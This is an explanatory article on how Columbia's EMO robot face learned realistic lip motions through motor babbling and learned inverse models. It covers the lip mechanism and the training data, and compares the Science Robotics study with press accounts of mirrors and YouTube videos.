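# How Columbia's EMO robot face learned to move by watching itself

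## EMO and the idea of a robot that models itself

EMO is a robot head with soft silicone skin, built at Columbia University's Creative Machines Lab to move its lips in time with speech. Yuhang Hu led the work for a PhD, and Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering, directs the lab. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots*, by Hu, Lin and colleagues, appeared in *Science Robotics* on 14 January 2026. The team built a lip mechanism with ten degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), had the robot make random facial movements in front of a camera, and trained neural networks on the recordings to find the motor commands behind a given lip shape. Nobody programmed a mouth shape for each sound. To make the robot speak, software generates a video of its face saying the words, and a network supplies commands that reproduce the video on the physical face. The lips followed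 the target video more closely with this method than with any of five baselines, and the error stayed in much the same range across eleven languages. In a survey of 1,300 people, each of whom saw three versions of the robot's performance, about 62% picked the version made with this method as the best match.

Columbia Engineering's press release of the same day, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), gives a somewhat different account, which includes 26 facial motors, a mirror and hours of YouTube videos. The study is the better guide to what the team did.

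One reason to focus on lips is that people look at them. Hu and colleagues say lips attract nearly half of visual attention in conversation, but the measurement they cite, 50 to 55% of gaze time, comes from people listening in noisy surroundings. The other reason is the "uncanny valley". In *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), the authorized translation of a 1970 essay, Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost but not quite human and the warmth turns to unease. He also proposed that movement makes the unease worse. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 72 studies and found a large effect, but no consensus on which theory explains it.

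### Why a face is hard to control

The position of a rigid robot arm's hand can be calculated with ordinary trigonometry from the lengths of the arm's segments and the angles of its joints. This method doesn't work for a soft face. When a motor turns, a connector behind the lip pushes or pulls on a patch of silicone. The patch drags the skin around it, and the stretched skin pulls back on that motor and its neighbours. So how far one corner of the mouth moves depends on what the rest of the mouth is doing.

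An animated face on a screen has none of these problems, because software can put any point of its digital mesh wherever the animator wants it. Hu and colleagues list the difficulties of a physical face: the inertia of the motors, the mechanics of elastic skin, parts that can collide, and a possible lag between a command and its execution. A robot may also be unable to form some lip shapes that are easy to draw.

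In *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling*, Li, Huang and Li (2026) tried a simple formula on a silicone-skinned robot head with 14 degrees of freedom around the mouth. They described a human mouth by 27 numbers, such as how far the jaw is open and how far the lips are rounded, and computed each motor's position as a weighted sum of those numbers. The formula is M = W·V, where V holds the 27 numbers, W the weights and M the motor positions. It is linear, so doubling every number in V makes every motor move twice as far. Li and colleagues write that a purely linear mapping frequently fails to look human, because silicone stretches nonlinearly and the linkages behind it are never exact. They kept the formula as a first guess, ran the robot, judged the result by eye and corrected the important weights by hand.

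### Lip movement by rule

Most talking robots have relied on rules that somebody wrote in advance, usually in one of two forms.

One form is a table that matches phonemes, the units of speech sound, to visemes, mouth shapes that each go with one or more phonemes. The sounds *b*, *p* and *m* all begin with closed lips, so they can share a viseme. Li and colleagues sort more than 60 sound units of Mandarin into 14 visemes this way. The robot's software breaks a sentence into phonemes, looks up the shape for each one and moves the motors to form each shape in turn.

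The other form opens the jaw according to how loud the sounds are, regardless of which sounds they are. It is fast, takes little computation, and needs no transcript. But because it moves only the jaw, it cannot round the lips or draw back the corners of the mouth, and it will open the mouth on a loud *m*, when the lips should be closed.

Euclid, a robot that Strathearn and Ma described in *A Novel Speech to Mouth Articulation System for Realistic Humanoid Robots* in 2021, uses both forms. Its jaw follows the strength of the audio signal. A reading between 0 and 10,000 is converted to a motor position between 0 and 180, so a reading of 5,000 puts the motor at 90. The lips follow a table whose entries are ranges of signal readings rather than phonemes. To build it, Strathearn and Ma played words through the system, watched the readings on a monitor and noted which range went with which sound.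 *L* gave readings of 3,250 to 3,300, *O* 3,350 to 3,440 and *U* 3,420 to 3,530. A series of "if" statements then set the lip motors according to the range.

The last two ranges overlap. "Hello" has the range 4,536 to 4,539, but the software handled the word "after" badly, so Strathearn and Ma gave it a single identifier, 4,580. They also had to keep the volume constant, because a louder voice would shift all the readings, and they warn that adding more words can make the system unstable. They call the method machine learning, although a person found the ranges.

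Still, it worked rather well on their test. They compared videos of Euclid and ten other humanlike robots, counting how many lip positions matched those of a person speaking the same words. Euclid matched 52 of 60, or 86.7%. The next best, Hanson Robotics' Sophia, reached 70.7%, and most of the others scored below a third. Euclid's score comes from one 17-word clip, and each robot spoke different words, so the ranking is rough. The test does show that careful rules can do a decent job on a short stretch of speech in a known voice.

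An older method replaces the table with a formula. In *Speech-driven lip motion generation for tele-operated humanoid robots* (2011), Ishi, Liu and colleagues wanted a robot's lips to follow the live voice of a distant operator. They used formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, which shift from vowel to vowel. The first two formants place a vowel on a two-dimensional map. The method rotates this map around the central vowel to determine how far the lips should open, with a single parameter to adjust for each speaker. Ishi and colleagues' *Evaluation of formant-based lip motion generation in tele-operated humanoid robots* (2012) extended the method to lip width and tested it on two robots, Telenoid-R2 and Geminoid-F. Viewers found the result more natural than movement copied from video or motion capture of the speaker.

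A companion study, *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation* (2012), compared Geminoid-F with an animated face, which got the highest scores for naturalness. Ishi and colleagues count this as a success for the formula. The scores may also reflect how much is lost when a physical lip has to form the correct shape, though an animated face and an android differ in many other ways.

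Hu and colleagues accept that rules can produce accurate lip movement, and they call the table method simple and transparent. They gave it up for three reasons:

- Somebody has to design every movement, which takes a lot of time.
- The speed of each movement has to fit the speech, so the system needs a transcript and some grasp of what the words are.
- Hand tuning doesn't improve with more data. A robot that has talked for a thousand hours is no better at it than on the first day.

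They add that rules may lack the flexibility for expressive speech, different speakers and several languages. I think the third item on the list matters most, since a patient team could do the work that the first two require.

 

Static tables, which give each sound one fixed shape, also fail to capture how speakers blend neighbouring sounds. In the Mandarin syllable *tu*, the lips are already rounding for the *u* while the tongue is making the *t*. Li and colleagues measured the effect on four short sentences by comparing the computed jaw opening with a human speaker's. Static shapes joined by straight lines gave an average correlation of 0.155, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they stored each viseme as a short movement, blended neighbouring ones, scaled the movement with the energy of the voice and smoothed the result, the correlation rose to 0.595. Both figures are for the computed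 movement, without any interference from silicone.

The rule-based approach is still in use. In its favor, Li and colleagues argue that engineers cannot directly correct one bad movement in a large learned model, and that such models often need more computing power than a robot carries.

### Learning from recorded movements

Alternatively, the robot can collect examples of what its own face does. A simple face might have just two motors, one that pulls the corners of the mouth outward and one that lowers the jaw. Each takes a command between 0 and 1. A computer sends a few random commands, and a camera takes a picture after each one. The numbers below are invented, and two measurements represent each picture.

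| Corner motor | Jaw motor | Mouth width | Mouth opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 | 0 | 60 mm | 0 mm |
| 0 | 1 | 46 mm | 20 mm |
| 1 | 1 | 52 mm | 16 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 54 mm | 11 mm |

Motor babbling, named after the babbling of infants, means making random movements and recording what each one does. Even these five rows show that simply adding the motors' separate effects can give the wrong result. The corner motor alone widens the mouth by 10 mm and the jaw motor alone narrows it by 4 mm, so adding the two effects predicts a width of 56 mm. The camera recorded 52 mm, because skin that the jaw has already stretched can't stretch as much further.

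A forward model predicts the result of a command. Suppose nobody has tried the command (1, 0.5), which lies halfway between the second and fourth rows. A crude forward model would average those rows and predict a mouth 56 mm wide and 8 mm open. With more rows, a neural network could learn how the skin's actual movement differs from these linear estimates. The same lab used a forward model in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), where a legged robot predicts from its motor commands how it will move.

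An inverse model goes the other way, from a desired result to a command. For a mouth 53 mm wide and 12 mm open, the last row is closest, so the answer is roughly (0.5, 0.5), perhaps with a little more jaw. For a mouth 70 mm wide there is no good answer, because no row in the table is close. Inverse models also have a problem that forward models don't, because on a real face two different commands may produce the same picture, and the model has to pick one. Speech needs an inverse model because the robot starts with a desired lip shape and has to find the command that produces it.

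Both models can learn from the same five rows without anyone labeling them. In ordinary supervised learning, people supply the right answer for each training example, for instance by writing "smile" under a photograph. Here the computer already has a record of the command it sent before each picture, and that command is the answer. This is called self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the data themselves. People still build the face, set up the camera and decide what range of random commands to allow.

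Five rows are enough for a rough guess with two motors. In *Smile Like You Mean It*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) had an earlier face from the lab, Eva 2.0, babble for 16,000 steps with ten motors, each with five possible settings. That allows 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million, so the recordings covered fewer than two in every thousand, and a lookup table would be almost entirely empty. The network has to estimate the rest from the recorded pairs, using whole images with many thousands of pixels instead of two measurements.

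A self-model here is a model of how a robot's body looks or moves when its motors act, learned from the robot's own data. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) explain that a robot can use a self-model to work out the results of several possible actions without physically trying any of them. This describes a forward model, and the lab's earlier self-modeling robots mostly fit that description. EMO fits it less well. Hu and colleagues say they used a learned self-model to deal with the elastic skin, but the network that drives the lips is an inverse model. It takes a compressed picture of the desired face and the most recent motor commands, and returns the next commands.

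## The face: silicone skin, lips and motors

EMO's network sends its commands to servo motors, which turn to a given angle and hold it. The motors move the silicone through linkages, which are rigid bars joined by pivots. The version the lab presented in 2024 had no voice, and its lips still needed work, according to Science News' *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile — and smile back*. Hu told the magazine that people "immediately lose interest" when a robot moves only its jaw to talk. For the 2026 study, the team built a mouth for speech.

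### The lip mechanism

Hu and colleagues divide the mouth's ten degrees of freedom among four parts:

| Part | Degrees of freedom | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 (two on each side) | Draw back or push outward |
| Upper lip | 3 | Up and down, turning outward on the way down |
| Lower lip | 2 | Up and down, tipping outward on the way up |
| Jaw | 1 | Open and close |

Two stacked motors control each corner of the mouth. A single motor could only move the corner back and forth along a fixed path, but two can place it anywhere within a small area. Hu and colleagues say this arrangement lets the robot pucker and seal its lips tightly.

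The second motor matters because it controls a second degree of freedom, which lets the linkage move a point within an area instead of along a single path. A flat linkage of n bars and j simple pivots has 3(n − 1) − 2j degrees of freedom, because one bar stays fixed, each of the others could slide in two directions and rotate, and every pivot removes two of those freedoms. Four bars in a loop with four pivots have 3 × 3 − 8 = 1 degree of freedom, and five bars with five pivots have 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. In *Morpheus*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used flat five-bar linkages for the mouth corners of their own robot face, so the corners can rise in a smile or drop in a frown.

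To say *w*, *r* or *u*, the lips narrow and turn outward. EMO's upper lip needs no extra motor to turn outward, because the connector behind it rotates outward as it descends, so lowering the lip also makes it pout. The lower lip has a pivot, not driven by a motor, that lets it tip outward and adapt to the soft silicone as it rises. Engineers call a mechanism like this underactuated, meaning that it has more ways to move than motors to control them.

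This saves motors but presumably reduces control, since the software can't set a lip's height and its outward turn separately. The lips move toward each other for both *m* and *w*, but only *w* needs a pout, so the difference has to come from the corners of the mouth, the jaw and how far each lip moves.

### Linkages or cables

*Facially expressive humanoid robotic face* (Faraj, Selamet and colleagues, 2020) describes the lab's earlier face, Eva, which moved its skin with steel wires that ran through tubes. A cable can pull skin but goes slack when pushed, so the skin has to spring back by itself. Pushing a lip forward is harder still, because the cable would have to pull from in front of the mouth. A rigid bar can move the lip both ways, which Hu and colleagues regard as the main advantage of their design.

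Human facial muscles, like cables, can only pull, yet people pucker by tightening muscle that encircles the mouth. A cable-driven face could in principle do the same with enough cables in the right places. *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System and Its Evaluation* (2026) describes a robot with 65 wire-driven artificial muscles over a skeleton modelled on human bones. Its builders aimed to reproduce 47 "action units", the small movements into which a standard coding system divides facial expressions. They object to linkages because the rigid parts have to fit into a space the size of a face, which limits their number and placement. Wires can run through tubes to motors elsewhere.

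Zhang and Yang's team describe rigid mechanisms as precise but hard to fit into a small space, and cables as compact but hard to control. Morpheus therefore uses strings for the nose and cheeks, where movements are small, and linkages for the eyes and mouth. Hu and colleagues at Columbia also chose linkages for EMO's lips, but they didn't test EMO against a cable-driven version of the same mouth, so it is unknown how much the linkages improve its speech.

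### Magnets behind the skin

The skin has to come off for repairs, and the attachment points on a soft face rarely end up in the right place the first time. Hu and colleagues super-glued small connectors to the inside of the silicone. Magnets in the connectors hold them to four mechanical holders behind the lips and align the skin with the mechanism. To change the skin, someone pulls the connectors off the holders and snaps another skin into place.

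This also made the mouth easier to design. With silicone, the team had to try a shape, move an attachment point and try again. On a cable-driven face, they would also have had to reset the zero point of the cables each time. If a cable is too loose, the motor turns for a while before anything moves, and if it is too tight, it distorts the face at rest.

Magnets separate if pulled hard enough. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) describes a head whose mouth has nine degrees of freedom. Its designers used snap fasteners wherever an actuator (a motor or other device that produces movement) deforms the skin, to keep the attachment stable, and used magnets only over the rigid parts of the skull. EMO has magnets at the moving points, so its skin is easier to remove but may also come loose more easily. Hu and colleagues give no figures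 for how often that happens.

Even with the magnets, it isn't easy to give EMO a face of a different shape. In *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) list EMO among the advanced faces that engineers designed for a single geometry. A new skin can go on the same holders only if its mouth is in roughly the same place. For a longer jaw or a wider mouth, someone has to redesign the linkages. Zhang and colleagues instead propose software that adapts a standard mechanism to fit a portrait.

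### The rest of the head and the number of motors

EMO's eyeballs contain high-resolution color cameras, which it uses to see people and follow their gaze. A microphone picks up speech, and small computers in the base control the motors. The robot's voice comes from a speaker, so its lips don't affect the sound. A badly formed *m* still sounds like an *m*, and only someone watching would notice.

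The number of motors is less clear. Columbia Engineering's press release gives a figure of 26 but doesn't mention the ten degrees of freedom. The *Science Robotics* paper does, but neither it nor the page where Hu and colleagues published their data mentions 26 motors. The Creative Machines Lab's *hello world_* page describes "numerous tiny motors" and a ten-degree-of-freedom lip mechanism, without giving a total number of motors. None of these sources explains how the two figures relate.

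The larger figure predates the new lips. It comes from *Human-robot facial coexpression* (2024), the lab's earlier paper on EMO, which describes a face with 26 degrees of freedom. Three of the 26 motors turned the neck and one worked the jaw, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Develop Horrifying Face-Mimicking Robot*. *Emo-tional Intelligence in Robots*, an article on the website Hackster, also includes the motors that tilt and rotate the head in the total.

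Most likely, ten is the number of motors for EMO's lips and jaw, and 26 is the total for the head. Robot builders often quote a total for the whole head. Eva had 25 motors, of which only 12 moved the facial skin, and Morpheus has 33 actuators, including 16 for the mouth and three for the neck. If EMO's total is still right and three motors still move its neck, that leaves 13 for the eyes, eyelids, brows and everything else, which is plausible. But the team rebuilt the mouth after 2024, and the press office may have reused the old total.

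Several news reports combined the figures incorrectly:

- Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately* has 26 motors, "each capable of moving in up to 10 degrees of freedom". A servo motor turns around one axis and so has one degree of freedom. Even a loose object floating in space has only six, three for its position and three for its rotation.
- *The Robot That Learned to Talk by Staring in the Mirror*, also on Hackster, assigns all 26 motors to the lips.
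- Nautilus' *The Quest for the Perfect Lip-Synching Robot* credits the magnetic connectors with the ten degrees of freedom. The connectors only join the skin to the mechanism. The motors and linkages supply the movement.

A robot's number of motors doesn't always equal its number of degrees of freedom. *Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot called Pengrui with 32 actuators and 48 degrees of freedom. Comparisons between robots therefore need to specify whether they count motors or degrees of freedom, and whether the count covers the mouth or the entire head.

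### Speech sounds in the design

Hu and colleagues used a table of mouth shapes when they designed EMO's mouth, though they didn't give one to its network. They wanted the mouth to cover 24 consonants and 16 vowels. This total of 40 is within their range of 37 to 41 phonemes for English. The average language has about 30 phonemes.

The researchers sorted the robot's mouth shapes into 12 viseme classes. Their cited source for typical human lip movements is a web page on the Preston Blair phoneme series, a set of mouth shapes that cartoon animators use. The lower lip touches the upper teeth in the class for *f* and *v*, the lips pout in the class for *w* and *r*, and the upper teeth show in the class for *h*, *l* and *n*.

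Forty sounds fit into 12 classes because many of the differences between them are out of sight, in the throat or behind the teeth. *L* and *n* differ in what the tongue and the soft palate do, and none of EMO's ten degrees of freedom moves a tongue. The classes are rough in places. For example, *h* has no fixed lip shape, because people usually say it with their lips already in position for the next vowel, as in "he" and "who".

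The Columbia team used viseme classes to help choose the face's motors and linkages, whereas Li and colleagues put theirs into the software that moves their robot. EMO's upper lip turns outward as it moves down because the designers knew that people pout when they say *w*.

EMO learned to move its lips by itself, but people designed its face to be able to pout. The learning method can find out which commands produce a pout only if the face can make one. A robot with only a hinged jaw could not find the shape for "oo", however many random movements it made.

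### What the face can't do

A servo has to speed up, travel and slow down while moving a linkage and a patch of silicone. Suppose a lip has to move 8 mm to close and averages 80 mm per second (both numbers are invented). It needs a tenth of a second to close and another tenth to open. If both movements have to fit into 0.15 seconds of speech, the lip must either start early or turn back before it has closed. Hu and colleagues say "mama" and "papa" are especially demanding because the lips have to open and close several times in quick succession. For Pengrui, Chen and Gao's team chose stepper motors, which they say respond faster and give the face a larger range of movement than traditional designs.

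Hu and colleagues write that the skin's pull on the motors makes some movements difficult or impossible. Silicone pulls back harder the further it stretches, so the last few millimetres of a wide mouth shape take the most force, and a servo under a heavy load can stop short of its commanded angle. The silicone between two holders has no connector, so it moves only as the surrounding skin pulls it. Morpheus has eight control points around the lips, three on each lip and one at each corner, and can probably form finer shapes than EMO. Its jaw can also slide sideways, which EMO's jaw can't do because it has only one degree of freedom.

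Rigid parts can also hit each other. During design, the software by Zhang, Lin and colleagues checks positions along each linkage's path for overlapping parts and calculates the shortest shifts that would separate them. If a mechanism would have to move too far from its proper place, the software makes the expression smaller instead, so crowding inside the head can leave a face with a smaller smile than its motors could otherwise produce.

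Hu and colleagues would like to add more degrees of freedom "in the appropriate ways", among other improvements. Lipson said in the press release that the team had particular difficulty with *b*, which needs a full seal, and *w*, which needs a pucker. The paired corner motors were supposed to make those two shapes possible.

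## How EMO watched itself: random movements, a camera and the mirror

EMO's motors can seal and pucker the lips, but at first the lab's software had no record of which commands produce those shapes. The team built that record through motor babbling. The procedure that Hu and colleagues describe is a simple loop:

1. The computer sends the motors a random command.
2. The motors turn and move the skin.
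3. A camera records a frame of the face.
4. The computer stores the frame together with the command.

The dataset is a list of pairs (X_t, A_t), where X_t is the frame at time t and A_t is the command. Hu and colleagues trained their networks on 20,000 real frames. Their published archive of commands and images is 94 megabytes. If it contains all 20,000 frames, each takes up less than 5 kilobytes on average, so the images must be small or heavily compressed.

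The frames are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from video, and neighbouring frames of a moving face look much alike. Hu and colleagues later reversed the recordings to double the training data for one network, which makes sense only if the frames form continuous movements. They don't give a frame rate, but at 30 frames per second, 20,000 frames would be about 11 minutes of video. Columbia Engineering describes "thousands" of random expressions and lip gestures, which would fit the number of frames if each one took up several.

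### Why nobody had to label the pictures

Hu and colleagues write that each frame was "annotated with motor commands". These annotations are the computer's own log of the commands it sent, so nobody had to label the frames by hand.

The method requires matching each camera frame to the right motor command. If a motor takes a tenth of a second to reach its position, a camera recording at 30 frames per second captures the result three frames after the command. Pairing each frame with the command sent at that instant would therefore teach the network slightly wrong matches. Hu and colleagues list such lag among the problems of physical faces, but they don't explain how they handled it during recording.

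Storing the command has an advantage over measuring the motor's final position. If stretched silicone stops a motor at 57 degrees when the command was 60, the stored pair still contains the command needed to make that face again, because the same command should meet the same resistance. The network can therefore learn to compensate for the skin's pull without anyone measuring it.

The camera's position doesn't need to be measured. Chen and colleagues made this point about the earlier face Eva 2.0, which learned without camera calibration. But the camera has to keep the same view, or the same command will produce different pictures. A new skin could cause a similar problem, since it may stretch differently from the one in the recordings.

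### Front view or side view

Hu and colleagues contradict themselves about the position of the camera that recorded the lips. They call it "front-facing" in the main text but "side-view" in the caption to their diagram of the method, where they say it was used to capture the lips' shape in three dimensions.

The angle matters most for pouting. If a pout pushes the lips forward by 6 mm, the picture from a camera straight ahead hardly changes, because the lips only come slightly closer. If the head turns 30 degrees away from the camera, the same pout shifts the lips sideways in the picture by the equivalent of 3 mm (6 × sin 30°). The turn makes a mouth 50 mm wide look only slightly narrower, at about 43 mm (50 × cos 30°). In full profile the whole 6 mm would show, but the width of the mouth and its far corner would no longer be visible.

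The team may have used two cameras, or a single camera facing a partly turned head. The second would fit their survey videos, which they filmed with the head at about 30 degrees to the camera to bring out the depth of the lip and jaw movements. They don't say whether they filmed the training recordings the same way.

### Was there a mirror?

According to Columbia Engineering's 2026 release, the researchers placed the face in front of a mirror so that it could learn how it moves. Reuters' *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans* (2026) also mentions a mirror, but in the reporter's words, not in the quotations from Lipson. The best evidence for the mirror is Lipson's statement to The Debrief in *This is the Missing Link in Robotics*. He said that nobody programs the motors directly, and that the AI learns by observing people and then "watching itself in the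 mirror, and comparing".

The study and its supplement describe only cameras. They use "mirror" only as a verb, for instance where predicted movements "mirror" those of human lips. The legend of a supplementary video showing the data collection mentions random lip movements but no mirror. The Creative Machines Lab's own description of the project doesn't mention one either, though the lab's list of press coverage includes an article called "Mirror Training".

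The idea of using a mirror seems to have come from the lab's earlier work. In *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?*, Columbia's release about the 2024 version of EMO, Evarts (2024) wrote that the researchers put the robot in front of a camera and let it make random movements for a few hours, much as people practice expressions in a mirror. Science News drew the same comparison. *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (Hu and colleagues, 2024), the data page for that study, lists the camera as an Intel RealSense D435i. In a 2021 photo caption, Columbia Engineering described Eva recording its random expressions with "the front camera".

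The mirror was probably a comparison in 2024 that was being described as real equipment by 2026. But Lipson directs the lab and presumably knows what it used, and the team could have used a mirror in an early trial or demonstration. The technical sources also leave a little room for one. On the 2026 data page, Hu and colleagues describe the images as "captured by the robot", which could mean the cameras in its eyeballs. The "front-facing" camera could conceivably be an eye camera pointed at a mirror, but the "side-view" camera almost certainly couldn't.

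No account gives the size or position of a mirror, or identifies the camera that would have recorded the reflection. The study doesn't give the make of the training camera or its distance from the face.

### What a mirror would change

With a mirror, EMO could use its own eye cameras as the sensor. This would affect the pictures in several ways.

EMO's reflection in a mirror would be reversed compared with the picture from a camera facing it. The camera records the robot's left mouth corner on the right side of the picture, while EMO's own eyes would see that corner on the left in a mirror. A network can learn equally well from either kind of picture, as long as the target pictures are the same kind. If someone trained it on reflections and then gave it ordinary video to imitate, a smile on one side of the face would come out on the other. Flipping the pictures would fix this, and the reversal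 would make almost no difference for a symmetrical mouth shape such as "oo".

The face would also look smaller. If the mirror is half a metre away, the reflection appears a metre from the eyes, so the mouth fills half as much of the picture's width as it would if the same camera were where the mirror is.

The more serious difficulty, which an external camera avoids, is that the eyes are part of the moving face. If an eye turned by 5 degrees, its line of sight would shift by almost 9 cm at the distance of the reflection, which is more than the width of a mouth. The lips would appear in a different place in the picture even if they hadn't moved. A closed eyelid would block the view. The team would have to hold the eyes still during babbling or correct each picture for where the eyes were pointing. To see its lips from 30 degrees to the side, EMO would have to turn its head that far and its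 eyes back toward the mirror.

With or without a mirror, each training pair would consist of a picture of the face and the command that produced it. The same pairs could train a model in either direction. In the Reuters story, Lipson speaks of a "motor-to-face kind of model", which sounds like a forward model, while the network in the study goes from face to motors. A mirror also wouldn't test whether EMO recognizes itself, because the software already treats every face in the recordings as EMO's.

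In the published procedure, a camera films the robot's face while a computer logs the commands. Whether there was a mirror makes little difference to this learning method. It matters more for how people picture the robot, because "watching itself in the mirror" suggests that the robot studies its reflection.

### Do random movements cover speech?

Ten motors can combine in far more ways than 20,000 frames can show, and the combinations that speech needs may be rare. To seal its lips for a *b*, EMO has to lower the upper lip, raise the lower lip and close the jaw, which together have six degrees of freedom. Assuming that each degree of freedom has its own motor, that a seal requires all six motors to be in the last fifth of their range, and that the commands are uniformly random and independent, the chance of a seal would be 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. That is about one seal in 20,000 frames. The "last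 fifth" is invented, and a looser requirement would give more seals, but the number falls quickly with each additional motor that has to be in the right position.

A network can estimate face shapes that lie between the ones in its data. This works less well for sealed lips, which are at the limit of the face's range of motion, so all the recorded examples lie to one side. Having few examples might help explain why Lipson found *b* difficult, though a mechanism that can't quite close the lips would also make it difficult.

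More data is one remedy. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, collected 129,431 pairs through "safe motor babbling" on a robot with 34 actuators in its face and neck. For comparison, they retrained EMO's method on these pairs. Its average error on three test clips was between 0.017 and 0.020, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported 0.012 to 0.014 for EMO with less than a sixth of the data. The robots, the test clips and the networks that measure the error were all different, so this doesn't show that extra data is useless, but it does suggest that the number of pairs is a poor guide to how well a face will speak. The comparison methods in *SingingBot* (2026) used fewer pairs, 10,000 sampled at random, for a face with 29 motors.

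Another remedy is to make the movements less random. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Awakening Facial Emotional Expressions in Human-Robot*, found that many of the expressions a robot makes at random look unnatural. Their robot, Rena, therefore moves at random, but within rules that people wrote. Both eyes move together, the brows either frown or rise, and the mouth smiles, looks sad or lifts its corners, but only one at a time. The resulting dataset has 9,000 images, and the rules avoid collecting grimaces that nobody wants. A network trained this way, though, has few examples of anything the rules exclude. That may be acceptable for single emotions, but it would suit speech less well, because people smile while they talk and their lips still have to close for an *m*.

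### How random EMO's movements were

Hu and colleagues don't mention rules like Rena's, but their dataset wasn't purely random either. They describe it in several ways:

- In their account of the method, the robot begins with "random facial movements" and no commands that are relevant to speech.
- In the results, the recordings include opening, closing, pushing out and drawing back the lips, along with combinations that resemble the shapes of vowels and consonants.
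- In the caption to their diagram, the robot generates "speech-relevant random commands".
- In the discussion of a baseline, the 20,000 samples are "distributed according to typical speech patterns".

These descriptions fit together most naturally if the robot started with random movements and the team then refined the dataset over four rounds, keeping the commands whose pictures came closest to frames of synthesized speech. "Random" would then describe the first round and "speech-relevant" the later ones. Somebody may instead have programmed the basic lip movements from the start and let the computer vary them. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the first commands, or how many of the 20,000 frames came from each round.

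They offer only weak evidence that the finished dataset resembles speech. One of their baselines picked commands from it at random, ignoring the audio, and still came closer to the target video than a jaw that followed the loudness of the voice. They attribute this to the speech-like movements in the data. But Fu and colleagues, who don't describe their babbling as speech-like, got the same ranking on their own robot, where random selection beat the loudness method on all three clips. A simpler explanation is that the loudness method does badly because it moves only the jaw.

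If the four rounds did shape the dataset, EMO learned what its motors do from its own movements, but which movements it learned from depended on a model of human speech. This is a reasonable way to use 20,000 frames, since a robot that has to talk gains little from learning every face it could make. It is also quite different from the press release's picture of a child making faces in a mirror.

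## How images of the face are compared with a target

To use its record of faces and commands for speech, EMO's software also needs a picture of the face to make next. It gets that picture from computer-generated video in which the robot's own face appears to say the words. For each frame of that video, the software looks for the most similar real frame.

### Where the target comes from

Hu and colleagues start with text, either a list of words or sentences from ChatGPT. A text-to-speech program turns the text into sound. Wav2Lip then redraws the mouth in every frame of the footage of EMO's babbling to fit the sound. This gives a list of pairs (X′_t, Y_t), where X′_t is the synthesized frame at time t and Y_t is the corresponding audio.

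The target is a synthesized video of EMO's own face, so it shows the same face as the recordings. If the target were a video of a person, the software would have the difficult task of working out which of EMO's pouts corresponds to a pout on lips of a different size, shape and color.

Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020) introduced Wav2Lip in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* to correct the lips in dubbed films and translated lectures. For each frame, their network receives a short stretch of sound and two copies of the face, one intact and one with the lower half blanked out. The blanked copy sets the head's position, and the intact one shows what the face looks like. The network returns the face with a new mouth, which the software pastes back into the video, so the eyes and background in EMO's target come from real footage.

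The intact copy shows whatever mouth shape EMO was making while it babbled. This probably does little harm, because Prajwal and colleagues took the intact copy from a random part of the video during training, so the network couldn't rely on the mouth in that copy for the answer.

The network learned from three scores. The first compares the drawn face with the real frame pixel by pixel, but the lips account for less than 4% of that score, so a network can do well on it while drawing the wrong mouth. The second comes from another network, the "lip-sync expert" of the title, which uses the lower half of the face in five successive frames to estimate the probability P that the lips match the sound. The penalty is −log P, about 0.1 when P is 0.9 and 2.3 when P is 0.1. The expert detected mismatched sound and lips with 91% accuracy, against 56% for the equivalent network in an earlier system.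 The third score penalizes faces that look artificial.

The synthesized video that Hu and colleagues call "ideal" can have imperfect lip sync. Prajwal and colleagues asked 14 people to rate lip sync on a scale from 1 to 5. With computer-generated speech, the kind EMO uses, videos from two versions of Wav2Lip scored 3.98 and 3.85, while the original videos with their own sound scored 4.83. On clips from British television, an automatic measure gave Wav2Lip's output a slightly lower error than real video, 6.39 against 6.74. But that measure comes from a network much like the expert network used to train Wav2Lip, so the human ratings are probably the better guide. If Wav2Lip draws a mouth wrongly, EMO's target is also wrong, and a perfect copy of it counts as a success.

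Hu and colleagues don't name the text-to-speech program they used. One citation after Wav2Lip's name is to a paper on text-to-speech, so they may have meant it for the other half of the sentence. They made the survey's reference clips with a different lip-sync program, Heygem, but don't say whether the robot's performances in the survey imitated video from Heygem or from Wav2Lip.

### The hours of YouTube

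The public account has a different second stage. Columbia Engineering's release says the researchers placed the robot in front of recorded videos of people talking and singing, described as "hours of YouTube videos", so that its AI could learn how mouths move with different sounds. The robot then had two models, one of its own face and one of human mouths, and could turn audio directly into motor action, according to the release. Live Science adds that the people in the videos were speaking different languages. The Creative Machines Lab writes that the robot learned to use its face "directly by observing humans".

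The study doesn't mention YouTube or any stage in which EMO watches people. On their data page, Hu and colleagues list images of the real robot with the matching commands, synthesized videos of the robot, and more synthesized videos for the evaluation. They say the evaluation videos contain no human recordings. The reference to different languages doesn't fit the study well either, because ten of the eleven languages in its test were "unseen during training". Nautilus was closer to the study, describing recordings of the robot and AI-generated videos of "ideal" lip movements.

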